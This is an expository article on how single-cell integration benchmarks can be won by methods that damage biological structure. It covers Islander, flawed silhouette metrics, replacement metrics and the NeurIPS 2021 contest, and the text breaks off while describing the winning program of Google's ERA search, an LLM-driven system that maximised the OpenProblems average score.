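Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025), in *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, built a neural network called Islander to test whether a method could win the benchmark while damaging the data. Its aggregate score was higher than that of any established method they tried, yet they advise against using it for actual integration. Islander is a null method, one known to be useless or harmful for the real purpose, which researchers run to see whether it scores well on a benchmark anyway.

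### Training on the labels

Islander is a three-layer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It passes a cell's gene activity through a layer of 128 units and then a layer of 16. The third layer turns the 16 outputs of that layer into a probability for each cell type. After training, those 16 outputs serve as the cell's embedding.

For a cell with embedding z, the probability of type k is

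pₖ = exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z + bⱼ),

where wₖ and bₖ are values that the network learns for each type. Training minimises −log p for the correct type, averaged over the cells. It also uses mixup, which blends two random cells into an artificial one and blends their labels in the same proportion. If a blend is 70% T cell and 30% fibroblast, the network should give those types probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Wang and colleagues trained on every cell, including the ones they later scored, in order "to maximize overfitting".

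The loss falls when all cells of one type gather in one region, apart from other types, and NMI, ARI, cell-type silhouette and cLISI reward the same separation. The loss does not use batch labels, but kBET and graph connectivity can also rise. This is because both are computed within one cell type at a time, and the network pulls all cells of a type together regardless of batch.

### Where the high score comes from

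Wang and colleagues trained a separate Islander on each of 11 human atlases, which together hold 3,510,450 cells and range from 15,457 cells (skin) to 888,263 (brain). They compared it with 13 other methods. Eight were integration methods, which they tuned by searching around the default settings, and three were general techniques for reducing data to fewer dimensions, such as principal component analysis (PCA). The other two, Geneformer and scGPT, are large networks that their developers pretrained on other single-cell data. Where possible, Wang and colleagues also scored the embedding that each atlas's creators had published.

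The aggregate score was scIB's 60/40 mean, computed from the raw values of 12 metrics. The paper reports that Islander "consistently outperformed all baseline strategies across all 12 metrics". Islander did outperform them on the aggregate score, but not on every metric. The table shows the results for the fetal lung atlas, which has 71,752 cells, 29 batches and 144 cell types. The benchmark software computes NMI and ARI for two clustering algorithms, Leiden and k-means.

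| Metric | Islander (first run) | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated labels | **0.818** | 0.661 (scPoli) |
| NMI, Leiden | **0.999** | 0.902 (scGen) |
| ARI, Leiden | **1.000** | 0.756 (scGen) |
| NMI, k-means | **0.901** | 0.802 (scPoli) |
| ARI, k-means | **0.449** | 0.347 (atlas authors) |
| Cell-type silhouette | **0.793** | 0.629 (scPoli) |
| cLISI | 1.000 | 1.000 (several) |
| Batch silhouette | 0.854 | **0.868** (PCA) |
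| iLISI | 0.124 | **0.165** (scGPT) |
| kBET | **0.889** | 0.869 (scPoli) |
| Graph connectivity | **0.972** | 0.906 (scGen) |
| Principal-component regression | 0.240 | **0.681** (scVI) |
| Bio-conservation mean | **0.851** | 0.712 (scPoli) |
| Batch-correction mean | 0.616 | **0.666** (scVI) |
| Aggregate | **0.757** | 0.657 (scANVI, scPoli) |

Islander leads on eight metrics, ties on cLISI and trails on three batch-correction metrics, including the two that don't use cell-type labels. Its lead over scANVI, one of the two runners-up, comes entirely from bio-conservation. Its higher bio-conservation score (0.851 against 0.673) adds 0.107 to its aggregate lead, while its lower batch-correction score (0.616 against 0.633) subtracts 0.007.

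Islander won on an aggregate of 12 of scIB's 14 metrics. The two left out, cell-cycle and trajectory conservation, are scIB's checks on biology beyond the labels, and the seven remaining bio-conservation metrics all compare the embedding with the labels. If the two were added to the biology group and Islander scored 0 for the cell cycle and 0.5 for trajectories (the value for an order unrelated to the original), its aggregate would fall to 0.677. scANVI would then overtake it by averaging more than 0.82 on the two. Islander could plausibly win the full benchmark too, but by a smaller margin.

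One of the label-copying controls in Open Problems is close to what a perfectly trained Islander would produce. On the provisional leaderboard for the next version, this control ranks first for ARI, NMI, cell-type silhouette and both isolated-label metrics, but 19th of 25 for cell-cycle conservation.

### What happened to the biology

The 144 labels include several subtypes of fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue. These subtypes blend into one another in the atlas authors' embedding, but Islander splits them into separate islands, so an analyst could no longer see that they form a continuum. The samples come from different weeks of gestation, and Islander also obscures the progression from early to late weeks, which is clear in the atlas authors' embedding.

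Islander also arranges the cell types differently each time it is trained. Wang and colleagues trained it three times on the same data and got nearly the same aggregate score each time (0.757, 0.751 and 0.756). But when they listed the five cell types closest to airway fibroblasts in each run, the three lists contained 14 different types out of a possible 15, including immune cells. A biologist using the embedding to find which cells resemble airway fibroblasts would get a different answer from each run.

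This is because the training loss depends on whether the output layer can separate the types, and very many arrangements of the islands allow that equally well. The network's random starting values largely determine which arrangement it ends up with. The metrics don't distinguish between these arrangements either, since they measure whether a cell is near others of its own type, not which other types are nearby.

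Wang and colleagues then rescored the same embeddings using 14 broad cell types instead of the 144 fine ones. Islander's best run fell to 0.523, below PCA at 0.557 and scVI at 0.701. Only the labels had changed, so Islander's high score had depended on how detailed they were.

The drop is weaker evidence of damage than it looks. The atlas authors' own embedding, which serves as the example of good biology, scored only 0.508 with the broad labels, lower than Islander. Graph connectivity is more informative. Islander's value fell from 0.97 to about 0.36, while the authors' embedding still scored 0.83. Cells of the same broad type thus no longer formed a connected group in Islander's embedding, which is the fault that the islands should produce.

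### scGraph, a metric for relations between cell types

Broad labels are often unavailable, so Wang and colleagues designed a metric called scGraph that checks the relations between cell types without them. The idea is that distances between cell types within a single batch are free of differences between batches, and can therefore serve as a reference. The paper and Genentech's *Islander*, the project's code page, describe the calculation:

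1. Discard batches with fewer than 100 cells and cell types with fewer than 10.
2. In each remaining batch, reduce the 1,000 most variable genes to principal components and find the centre of each cell type, ignoring the most extreme 5% of cells at either end.
3. Measure the distances between these centres, normalise them, and average them over the batches. This gives a reference table with a row for each cell type.
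4. Make the same kind of table from the embedding under test.
5. For each cell type, compute the correlation between its row in the reference and its row in the embedding. The weights are inversely proportional to distance, so close neighbours count most.
6. Average the correlations over all cell types. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

A batch need not contain every cell type. Nothing in the calculation rewards mixing batches, so scGraph cannot replace the batch-correction metrics.

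Islander has the lowest scGraph score on all 11 atlases. Its scores range from −0.335 on the eye to 0.361 on the COVID atlas and average 0.01, about what random positions would give. The benchmark omits the relations between cell types. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum, but Islander's training leaves these relations near random on average, because making them worse would not raise its benchmark score.

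scGraph also changes the order of the other methods. The table gives results for the fetal lung atlas. Wang and colleagues ran most methods both with all genes and with only the most variable ones, and where two values exist, the table shows the higher.

| Method | Aggregate, 144 types | Aggregate, 14 types | scGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islander | **0.757** | 0.523 | −0.011 |
| scANVI | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.585 |
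| scPoli | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.455 |
| scVI | 0.608 | **0.701** | 0.499 |
| Atlas authors | 0.607 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| Harmony | 0.560 | 0.662 | 0.570 |
| BBKNN | 0.509 | 0.565 | **0.693** |

BBKNN has the lowest aggregate in the table with fine labels and the highest scGraph score. The researchers who built the atlas had used BBKNN to integrate and annotate their data, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason for its lead. The centres in scGraph depend on those annotations, so the metric can be biased towards whatever method the annotators used. When Wang and colleagues retrained every method on the 31,020 fibroblasts alone, BBKNN's scGraph score was only 0.075, and PCA came first with 0.452. Islander again had the highest aggregate (0.786) and the lowest scGraph score (−0.036).

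They also acknowledge that scGraph favours embeddings that resemble PCA, as PCA's first place illustrates, because its reference comes from principal components. scGraph tends to penalise two-dimensional maps too, and it uses the centres of cell types, so it does not measure the positions of individual cells. They recommend it mainly for data where the differences between batches are biologically meaningful, as in the fetal lung, whose batches correspond to developmental stages. When the differences are purely technical, they consider scIB's emphasis on mixing more appropriate.

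It is uncertain how well scGraph would detect a different bad method, because its designers adjusted it with Islander in mind. They rejected a version based on log-transformed counts that did not flag the islands effectively. The scores also depend on the weighting. In the example output on Genentech's code page, Islander scores 0.160 and Geneformer 0.498. With equal weights, Islander scores higher than Geneformer, 0.847 to 0.799, so scGraph would have missed the flaw it is meant to expose.

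Wang and colleagues concede that someone could also build a null method for scGraph, but they expect this to be harder and take that as a sign of robustness. It may not be very hard, because a developer could put all cells of each type at almost the same point and arrange these points so that the distances between them match the reference table. This embedding should score close to 1 on scGraph and do very well on the label metrics, but it would erase the differences between cells of the same type.

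Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study those differences in *Benchmarking deep learning methods for biologically conserved single-cell integration*. They evaluated 16 integration methods that use batch and cell-type information in different ways. All were built on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each cell into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the cell from them. The comparison showed that scIB does not adequately measure how well a method preserves information within cell types. Yi and colleagues therefore propose scIB-E, a benchmark with additional metrics for this, and a correlation-based loss that helps networks keep variation within cell types. Using cell annotations from lung and breast atlases, they report that their approach preserves more of the biological signal. Since they developed the loss and the metrics together, metrics from another group would be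 a stronger test of the loss.

scIB-E and scGraph cover different gaps. scGraph would probably miss a method that collapses each cell type to a point, and a metric of variation within types could miss one that shuffles the types around. Neither repair has reached the main leaderboard so far, since the next version of OpenProblems adds only metrics of batch mixing.

### Is this only label leakage?

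Islander received the same labels that the metrics use as the correct answers. In most of machine learning, that would disqualify it, and a sceptic could say the study only shows that cheating raises a score.

However, the benchmark allows methods to use labels, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison, scANVI, scGen, scPoli and a fine-tuned version of scGPT also received them. The first three have the highest aggregate scores of the established methods on the fetal lung atlas, at 0.657, 0.636 and 0.657. The best method without labels, scVI, has 0.608. Islander beat competitors that also used labels by 0.10, so access to labels alone cannot explain its lead over them.

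Using labels doesn't have to damage the data either. scANVI extends scVI with cell-type labels, so comparing the two roughly shows what the labels contribute. On the fetal lung atlas with variable genes, scANVI has higher bio-conservation than scVI (0.673 against 0.569) but lower batch correction (0.633 against 0.666). Its scGraph scores are higher than scVI's on seven of the 11 atlases, whereas they should be lower if the labels had pushed scANVI towards islands.

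Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they changed only Islander's loss. They trained one variant with a triplet loss, which penalises placing a cell closer to a cell of another type than to one of its own. Its aggregate score was 0.665, still above every established method, and they judged its embedding more biologically valid. Another variant, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls cells of the same type together and pushes others apart, scored 0.620 and produced distortions detectable with scGraph. All these networks had the same labels and architecture, so the harm depends on how the loss uses the labels.

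The objection is right that the study doesn't show how Islander would place new cells without labels, because Wang and colleagues scored it on its own training cells. Its score might well fall on new cells, which would be data overfitting. But the benchmark doesn't test this, because it supplies labels with every dataset. A developer can retrain Islander on each new atlas and get a high score again, as happened 11 times. Leakage therefore lets Islander score high on each new dataset while still distorting the biology, which is metric overfitting.

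scANVI's position is more ambiguous than Islander's. It is a serious method, and someone with reliable labels has good reason to use it. But users rarely see how much of its score comes from the labels it was given. Open Problems ranks scANVI among the ordinary methods, while the two embeddings made from labels alone count as controls. Atlas builders also choose it by the average. Besides the prostate atlas of Cho and colleagues, *Mapping a differentiation architecture for hard tissue mineralization with large-scale single-cell atlases* used scANVI for its atlas of teeth because it had the highest 60/40 score of 19 methods and configurations. That project did include cell-cycle conservation, and it checked separately that two major groups of cells had kept their identity. *A benchmark of semi-supervised scRNA-seq integration methods in real-world scenarios* concentrates on methods that use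 labels for some of the cells. It also ranks them by the 60/40 mean, so comparing like with like does not by itself remove the incentive to fit the labels.

### The NeurIPS 2021 competition

Competitors in a contest with prizes had trained on a benchmark's annotations well before Islander. The OpenProblems organisers ran the contest in 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, using new bone-marrow data from 12 donors, processed at four sites. In one task, joint embedding, teams had to combine two kinds of measurement from each cell into an embedding of at most 100 dimensions. The measurements were either gene activity and chromatin accessibility ("Multiome" data) or gene activity and surface proteins ("CITE-seq" data).

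The rules in Open Problems' *Task 3* list six metrics. Four measured conservation of biology (NMI, cell-type silhouette, cell-cycle conservation and trajectory conservation), and two measured batch removal (batch silhouette and graph connectivity). The organisers announced a 60/40 weighting, but *Multimodal single cell data integration challenge*, an account of the results by Lance, Luecken and colleagues (2022), describes the score as an average of the six.

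The labels used to compute the metrics were public for part of the data, and the organisers expected models trained on those labels to have an advantage. The organisers could not tell which pre-trained models had used the labels, so they awarded separate prizes for pre-trained models and for "online" models, which saw only the test data.

A team called Amateur, from Stanford and Tsinghua, won both pre-trained categories, according to the list of winners from Open Problems. Its network minimised

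0.7 × reconstruction + 0.2 × cell type + 0.05 × cell cycle + 0.05 × batch.

The first term measures how well the network reconstructs the input. The second and third measure how well parts of the embedding predict the annotated cell type and the cell-cycle score. The last trains another part to predict the batch as randomly as possible. The last three terms closely follow the competition's metrics. The cell-type term corresponds to NMI and silhouette, the cell-cycle term to the cell-cycle metric, and the batch term to the two batch-removal metrics. Liu, Zeng and Xu explain in *Team: Amateur* that they used the annotations only in pre-training. On the test cells, which had no annotations, the network only continued to minimise the reconstruction error. Unlike Islander, it therefore had to generalise to cells whose labels it had never been given, and the reconstruction term encouraged the embedding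 to retain more than the labels.

The advantage the organisers expected was small. Lance and colleagues report that the best pre-trained and online models had similar scores. The winner of the online category for CITE-seq data used a simple linear method, and only 14 of 25 teams beat a baseline from 2018. The competition confirms that a leading entry trained on the annotations behind the metrics, but offers little evidence that this determined who won.

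A weakness in the two batch metrics had more effect on the result. Several winning methods made no explicit attempt to remove batch effects, so the organisers re-examined these metrics and found that neither separated the entries well enough. Graph connectivity was too easy to satisfy, and batch silhouette could overlook the large differences between sites because it compares each cell's group only with the nearest other group. When Lance and colleagues added metrics that took the sites into account, their assessments of how well the best entries had removed batch effects from the Multiome data diverged.

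## The silhouette metrics, a flawed component inside the average

Batch silhouette, the metric that failed to detect differences between sites in the 2021 competition, is a standard part of the averages used to rank integration methods. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, show that it can give near-perfect scores to data with strong batch effects. They also criticise cell-type silhouette, which is used to score how well integration preserves biological differences. Such flaws distort a ranking even if no developer deliberately exploits them, because every method's average includes the faulty scores.

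### From counting clusters to scoring integration

Rousseeuw introduced the silhouette in 1987 to judge how well an algorithm has clustered unlabelled data. For a single cell,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the cell's mean distance to the other cells in its own cluster and b is its mean distance to the cells of the nearest other cluster. The value lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when the cell sits well inside its own cluster, 0 when the two clusters are equally close, and negative when the other cluster is closer.

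Analysts used the average of s to choose the number of clusters. Rautenstrauch and Ohler illustrate this with 4,000 simulated points in three true clusters. When an algorithm split the points into two, three and four clusters, the averages were 0.72, 0.78 and 0.62 respectively, so the average was highest for the correct number.

Integration benchmarks take the groups from labels instead of a clustering algorithm, and they use silhouette scores to compare different embeddings instead of different clusterings of one embedding. For cell-type silhouette, the groups are cell types and the score is (average s + 1)/2. A score of 0.5 therefore means the types overlap, which is a bad result.

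Batch silhouette groups the cells of each type by batch, and the goal is for the batches to overlap. Each cell scores 1 − |s|, and the benchmark software averages these scores over the cells of each type and then over the types. An older version, still in use, groups cells by batch regardless of type. On simulated data with two batches and three cell types, it gave integrated data 0.98 and unintegrated data 0.96.

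### The nearest-cluster fault

Batch silhouette is flawed because b measures distance only to the nearest other batch. For example, suppose there are four batches of equal size, all of one cell type, two from each of two sites. The mean distance between cells is 1 within a site, whether or not they share a batch, and 10 between sites. Every cell then has a = 1. Its nearest other batch is the one from the same site, so b = 1, s = 0 and the score is a perfect 1, although the sites are far apart. The score would still be 1 if the distance between sites were 100.

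If b is instead the average over all the other batches, it becomes (1 + 10 + 10)/3 = 7. Then s = 6/7 and the score falls to about 0.14. This averaging is the main change in the batch-removal-adapted silhouette (BRAS), the repaired metric that Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose. BRAS also replaces straight-line distance with cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two cells' coordinate vectors, so its values would differ from the ones here.

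The fault can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a method closes the gap between the sites but leaves every batch slightly distinct, with a mean distance of 1 within a batch and 1.2 between any two batches. Then b = 1.2 under either definition, and the corrected output scores 0.83. Batch silhouette ranks the uncorrected data higher, with a score of 1. With b averaged over all other batches, the uncorrected data scores only 0.14, and the corrected output ranks higher.

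Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulations show the same pattern. They placed four batches of one cell type in two pairs and moved the pairs apart. Batch silhouette was 0.98 with no batch effect, 0.96 with a mild one and 0.98 with a strong one. They also simulated gene counts for 4,000 cells of three types, with no, mild, intermediate or strong differences between two groups of batches. *Metrics Matter*, the preprint of the study, reports nearly identical scores, close to the maximum, in every case.

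Atlases pool studies that each have several donors, so their batches are often nested within sites or laboratories. According to the preprint, early studies used batch silhouette on small datasets without such nesting, where the fault did not show.

### Bone marrow, lung and breast

Rautenstrauch and Ohler then compared embeddings of real data with increasing degrees of integration. They started with plain PCA. For weak integration, they chose genes that vary across the batches before running PCA. For full integration of the lung and breast atlases, they used the atlas creators' published embeddings. For the bone-marrow data from the NeurIPS 2021 competition, they used their own method, liam, at two strengths.

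| Dataset | Cells | Batches | Batch silhouette | Cell-type silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, subset | 24,704 | 4 samples from 2 sites | Favours embeddings with stronger batch effects | Almost the same for no integration and weak integration |
| Human Lung Cell Atlas, healthy cells | 584,944 | 14 datasets | Right order, small differences | About the same for weak and full integration |
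| Human Breast Cell Atlas, healthy cells | 51,367 | 16 pools of donors | Order reversed, worst embedding first | Right order |

The full bone-marrow dataset of 69,249 cells gave the same result as the subset. But the correct ranking of embeddings is not known for real data. Rautenstrauch and Ohler inferred it from plots and from how they had produced each embedding, and on the bone marrow the embeddings they judged best came from their own method. The simulations are firmer evidence because the size of their batch effect is known. The breast atlas also helps because another group made its integrated embedding. Malte Luecken, who led the scIB study, was one of the paper's reviewers.

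The case against cell-type silhouette is more mixed, as the breast atlas shows. Its main weakness is that it gives higher scores to compact, round, well-separated clusters, a shape with no particular biological meaning. In one simulation, three embeddings that were equally good biologically scored between 0.77 and 0.93. In another, three very different layouts all scored 0.65, including one with two similar cell types and one where a strong batch effect had split the types. The separate islands that Islander produces also score higher because of their shape.

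Silhouette metrics are widely used to evaluate batch removal. Rautenstrauch and Ohler searched the Nature Portfolio journals up to April 2025, read the matches and found 66 papers that used one for this purpose, some on spatial or image-based data. The count covers only one publisher, so the total is probably much higher. It does not show how many of the papers would have reached a different conclusion with another metric.

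### BRAS, CiLISI and their limits

Rautenstrauch and Ohler urge benchmarks to drop the unadjusted silhouettes. For batch removal, they recommend BRAS or CiLISI, an existing metric that computes iLISI within each cell type and averages the results, weighted by the number of cells. CiLISI counts the batches among a cell's neighbours. In the four-batch example, the neighbours come from only two batches, so the scaled score is (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. BRAS and CiLISI both ranked all the real and simulated data correctly, but their values differed noticeably on the lung atlas because BRAS is less sensitive to local differences in composition.

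For biology, they recommend ARI and NMI, which ranked the embeddings as expected, whereas cLISI hardly separated them. Mixing and biology metrics also need to be read together. In a simulation with neither batch effects nor differences between cell types, CiLISI was high, but the low ARI showed the loss of biology.

None of this reduces the dependence on labels, and a network like Islander could still score well on all four recommended metrics.

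Neighbour-counting metrics are sensitive to differences in cell-type proportions between batches, a weakness that batch silhouette largely avoids. *CellMixS*, a comparison of eight measures of batch mixing, tests this on simulated data by removing more and more cells of one type from one batch while keeping the batch effect constant. With a moderate batch effect, LISI scores had clearly changed once 30–50% of those cells were gone, but silhouette hardly moved. An analyst could mistake the change in LISI for a change in batch effect. CiLISI probably has the same weakness, since uneven numbers of cells from each batch within a cell type also change the mix of neighbours.

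Silhouette also performed poorly in other tests in *CellMixS*. One test replaced a growing share of the batch labels with random ones, which should make the batches look increasingly well mixed. On a dataset with a moderate batch effect, silhouette's correlation with the share of random labels was only 0.16. Graph connectivity could not change, because its formula does not use batch labels. In simulations with 13 strengths of batch effect, kBET reached its limit while the effect was still weak, so it could not distinguish a moderate batch effect from a severe one.

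Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE*, built separate scenarios to isolate the effects of uneven batch sizes, cell types missing from some batches, and clusters of different shapes. They compared iLISI, silhouette, kBET and graph connectivity, and found conditions under which each fails. They designed a new metric, sBEE (single-cell Batch Effect Evaluator), to avoid these failures.

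sBEE gives each cell two scores between 0 and 1. One compares the cell's distance to cells of its type in its own batch with its distance to those in other batches, and penalises the cell if its own batch is closer. The other compares the mix of batches among its same-type neighbours with the overall mix for that type. In the four-batch example, the neighbours come from two batches where four would be expected, so this second score would fall.

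According to the scib-metrics documentation for *scib_metrics.sbee*, each cell's result is the harmonic mean of its two scores. Scores of 1 and 0.1 combine to 0.18, whereas a plain average would give 0.55. Cells whose type occurs in only one batch receive a perfect distance score, since there is nothing to correct. Myradov and colleagues report that sBEE is stable across their scenarios, but they designed it based on what they had seen in those scenarios, so scenarios from another group would be a harder test.

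### Mixing scores that rise without better integration

Even a metric that measures mixing correctly can mislead a developer about why the mixing improved. *Integrating single-cell RNA-seq datasets with substantial batch effects* (Hrovatin, Moinfar and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in variational autoencoders, the family of networks that includes scVI. The training loss of these networks contains a term that pulls each cell's coordinates towards a standard normal distribution. Developers often raise this term's weight, the regularisation strength, to get stronger batch correction.

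Hrovatin and colleagues varied this weight on five pairs of datasets with large differences, such as mouse and human pancreatic islets, and trained the networks with several random seeds. As the weight rose, iLISI went up and NMI went down because the stronger term pushed some coordinates close to zero in every cell. When they rescaled each coordinate to the same variance, the changes in both metrics disappeared, so the changes did not reflect the usual trade-off between mixing and preserving biology.

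Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one that separates cell types and one that places two batches 5 units apart. If the second coordinate shrinks by a factor of 100, the gap between the batches becomes 0.05. The nearest neighbours then depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, and the batches appear well mixed. The network hasn't learned to distinguish technical differences from biological ones, and rescaling restores the gap. If the shrunken coordinate had carried a biological difference, that difference would also have vanished from the neighbour graph.

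iLISI is accurate here in a narrow sense, because the neighbours in the unscaled embedding really are more mixed. The mistake lies in treating a higher value as evidence that the method has become better at removing batch effects. A developer who tunes for the average may choose such a setting all the same.

*Probing as a new technique to assess single-cell RNA-seq batch correction* proposes a supervised score for the batch signal left after correction, and reports that it was more sensitive than existing metrics across six datasets and six correction methods. Depending on how the probe handles scale, such a score might detect batch differences in shrunken coordinates that distance-based metrics miss.

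Hrovatin and colleagues saw a different problem with adversarial training, in which a network learns to make the batches indistinguishable. If a cell type is rare in one dataset, the easiest way to match the datasets is to fill the gap with cells of another type. As they strengthened this training on the pancreas data, acinar cells, which make digestive enzymes, mixed with immune cells, and at the most extreme settings insulin-producing beta cells joined them. iLISI doesn't account for cell type, so this mixing improves the score. Hrovatin and colleagues propose a competing method without adversarial training, but their plain autoencoder also kept these cell types apart.

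### How much one metric moves the average

The scib-metrics package, which is widely used to compute the scIB metrics, added the repaired silhouette, BRAS, in June 2025 and made it the default in place of batch silhouette in July 2025, according to its change log. An author who updates the package can therefore get a different average from the same embedding.

Papers from 2026 differ in which silhouette metrics they use. *Stack* (Dong, Adduri and colleagues, 2026) uses BRAS to evaluate batch removal by a network trained on 149 million cells, but keeps the unadjusted cell-type silhouette. The system of Aygün and colleagues (2026) optimises for the OpenProblems mean, which includes the old batch silhouette.

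The next version of Open Problems also still uses the old formula. On its provisional leaderboard, unintegrated data rank 13th of 25 on batch silhouette, above Harmony and scANVI, but 24th of 26 on iLISI, well below both. Many runs are missing from this release candidate, but these three entries have the same number of results.

In a plain mean of 13 metrics, each metric has a weight of 1/13, so one bad component can move a method's score by at most 0.077. The earlier two-site example comes close to that limit. Under batch silhouette, the uncorrected data score 0.17 higher than the corrected output, which raises their overall mean by 0.013 relative to it. With b averaged over all other batches, they score 0.69 lower, which lowers their relative mean by 0.053. Changing this one formula therefore shifts the comparison by 0.066, enough to cancel an average advantage of 0.07 across the other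 twelve metrics.

Scaling can give a trivial error just as large an effect. In the simulation with paired batches, the embedding with the strong batch effect scored 0.98 and the one with the mild effect scored 0.96. This difference adds only 0.0015 to a 13-metric mean of raw values. But if these are the highest and lowest values among the competitors, scIB's scaling gives the embedding with the strong batch effect the full 0.077 that one metric can add. The fixed controls of OpenProblems limit this effect. On the provisional leaderboard they span roughly 0.53 to 0.985 on this metric, so the same difference would add about 0.003.

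Batch silhouette and the silhouette metrics for cell types and isolated labels are three of the 13 metrics in OpenProblems 2.0.0, and together make up 23% of the score. They have the same share in *SCITUNA*, a paper on an integration tool. *SCITUNA* gives nine biology metrics a combined weight of 60% and four batch metrics 40%, so batch silhouette alone counts for 10%. The tool beats Scanorama by 0.694 to 0.662, so an error of 0.32 in the difference between their batch silhouettes would account for the whole lead. The nearest-cluster fault cannot cause such an error here, because the test integrates two batches at a time and each batch has only one other to be compared with.

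Some leads are much smaller. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall scIB score of 53.7 out of 100 for its network and 52.7 for a simple linear autoencoder. If five batch metrics share the 40% weight equally, an error of about 0.13 in one of them, on a 0-to-1 scale, would be enough to close that gap.

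## Google's ERA, an AI search that maximised the average score

A computer can easily find leads this small by trying thousands of versions of a method and keeping whichever scores highest. ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), a system from Google Research and Google DeepMind, works this way. Aygün and colleagues presented it in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. They used it to produce 40 integration methods that score higher on OpenProblems than the published ones. They kept the benchmark's datasets out of the search, but the search and the final test used the same metrics.

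### How ERA searches

ERA works on "scorable tasks", where a formula can turn a program's output into one number. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments, receives a description of the task and an existing program, and rewrites the program. For single-cell integration, the prompt also includes the code for the evaluation metrics. ERA runs the new version in an isolated environment, scores it, and adds the score and output logs to the prompt for the next rewrite.

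The versions form a tree in which each one is linked to the version it came from. To decide which version u to extend next, ERA calculates

R(u) + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V(u))

for every version and picks the highest value. R(u) depends on how u ranks among the n versions so far, and is higher for better ones. V(u) is one plus the number of versions descended from u, and N is the sum of these counts over the whole tree. R(u) therefore favours versions that already score well, while the rest of the formula favours versions that the search has hardly built on. The constant c sets the balance. Aygün and colleagues tuned it on 16 contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and settled on 1.

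Suppose the tree has 100 versions, N is 400, and R runs from 0 for the worst version to 1 for the best. A version with no descendants gets a bonus of (20/100)/2 = 0.10, and one with 19 descendants gets (20/100)/21, or about 0.01. The difference equals about nine places in the ranking, so ERA would extend an eighth-place version with no descendants before returning to a leader with 19.

ERA adapts the formula from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which starts at the root of its tree each time and works down. ERA instead chooses from all versions at once, so it can go back to an early one when a series of rewrites stops improving the score.

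Ranks allow the same value of c to work for tasks with very different scores, but they don't reflect the size of an improvement. A version takes first place whether it beats the previous leader by 0.0001 or by 0.1. On an averaged benchmark, even a trade-off that barely raises the mean therefore counts as progress.

Researchers can steer the search by adding an idea to the prompt. Aygün and colleagues added summaries of published methods. They had Gemini compare pairs of finished programs so that ERA could combine the best parts of both. They also asked two other Google systems for ideas: Gemini Deep Research, which searches the literature and writes reports, and AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses.

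The request to Deep Research is for a method that does well on all twelve listed metrics, "aiming to maximize their average". All twelve come from OpenProblems. OpenProblems has a thirteenth metric, variable-gene conservation, but it applies only to corrected gene tables, and the requested method must produce an embedding. The method also must not use cell-type labels during integration, which rules out a network like Islander.

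### Forty methods above the leaderboard

For the AI search, Aygün and colleagues looked for a dataset outside OpenProblems but similar to those in it. They checked CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell data, for healthy human datasets with at least 2,000 cells, ten cell types and seven donors. Each dataset also had to include at least two of the measurement techniques found in OpenProblems. They picked one of the 22 candidates by hand and drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from it, each with roughly the same mix of batches and cell types as the full dataset.

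ERA scored every version on the training sample and selected the one with the best score. Aygün and colleagues ran the same search three times and used the validation sample to choose among the three selected programs. They scored the chosen program on the six OpenProblems datasets, which contain 1,747,937 cells, only after making that choice.

Each search produced 500 versions in about seven hours. Eleven searches started from basic ideas, and each ran three times. Nine of these ideas were methods on the leaderboard, including the six with the highest scores. The tenth was TabVI, a method with no public code, and in the eleventh search ERA received no advice. Aygün and colleagues then tried all 55 possible pairings of these eleven, as well as 21 ideas from the two other AI systems. If each of these later searches ran once, ERA wrote and scored about 54,500 programs in total.

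| Source of the idea | Methods | Higher than every published method |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ideas | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of basic ideas | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 40 |

The best ERA program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method when scANVI is excluded. Aygün and colleagues treat scANVI as a control because it trains on the labels that the metrics use. In Google's announcement of the work, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*, Dorfman and Brenner (2025) call the result a "14% overall improvement". The 14% is a rise in the mean of 78 scaled values. If ComBat's mean were 0.60, for example, the rise would be 0.084, or 6.6 summed over the 78 values. That total could come from small gains on every value or very large gains on a few.

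Many of the 87 programs did badly. Seven of the combinations and two of the AI co-scientist's ideas scored below a control that only shuffles coordinates within batches. Some failures were technical. ERA had worked with samples of 20,000 cells, so its search did not penalise programs that would run out of memory on a full atlas. The weakest TabVI program obtained only 45 of its 78 values, and OpenProblems counts missing values as 0.

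Of the 55 combinations of ideas, 24 beat both parent methods and another 22 beat one. Aygün and colleagues compared each combination with its two parents on only the metrics available for all three, which removes the effect of missing values.

ERA's programs also scored higher than the published methods after Aygün and colleagues had tuned those methods' settings on the training sample. But the tuning allowed only five trials per setting, so a method with six settings got 30 trials, while ERA tried 1,500 programs over three searches.

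The tree search may matter less than the number of attempts, because a strong enough model can raise an average score by writing many programs and keeping the best. In a separate test on the validation cells, Aygün and colleagues compared a search of 128 versions with the best of 1,000 programs that a language model had written independently. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the search scored 0.655 and the best independent program scored 0.631. With GPT-5, the best independent program scored slightly higher than the search, at 0.674 against 0.667, though scores typically vary by about 0.01 between runs.

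### The winning program

The winner came from a search that started with BBKNN. It processes the data in five steps:

1. Scale every cell to a total of 10,000 counts, take logarithms, and give each gene a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Run ComBat, a method from 2007 for an older technology, microarrays. ComBat estimates how each batch shifts and stretches the values of each gene, and reverses both.
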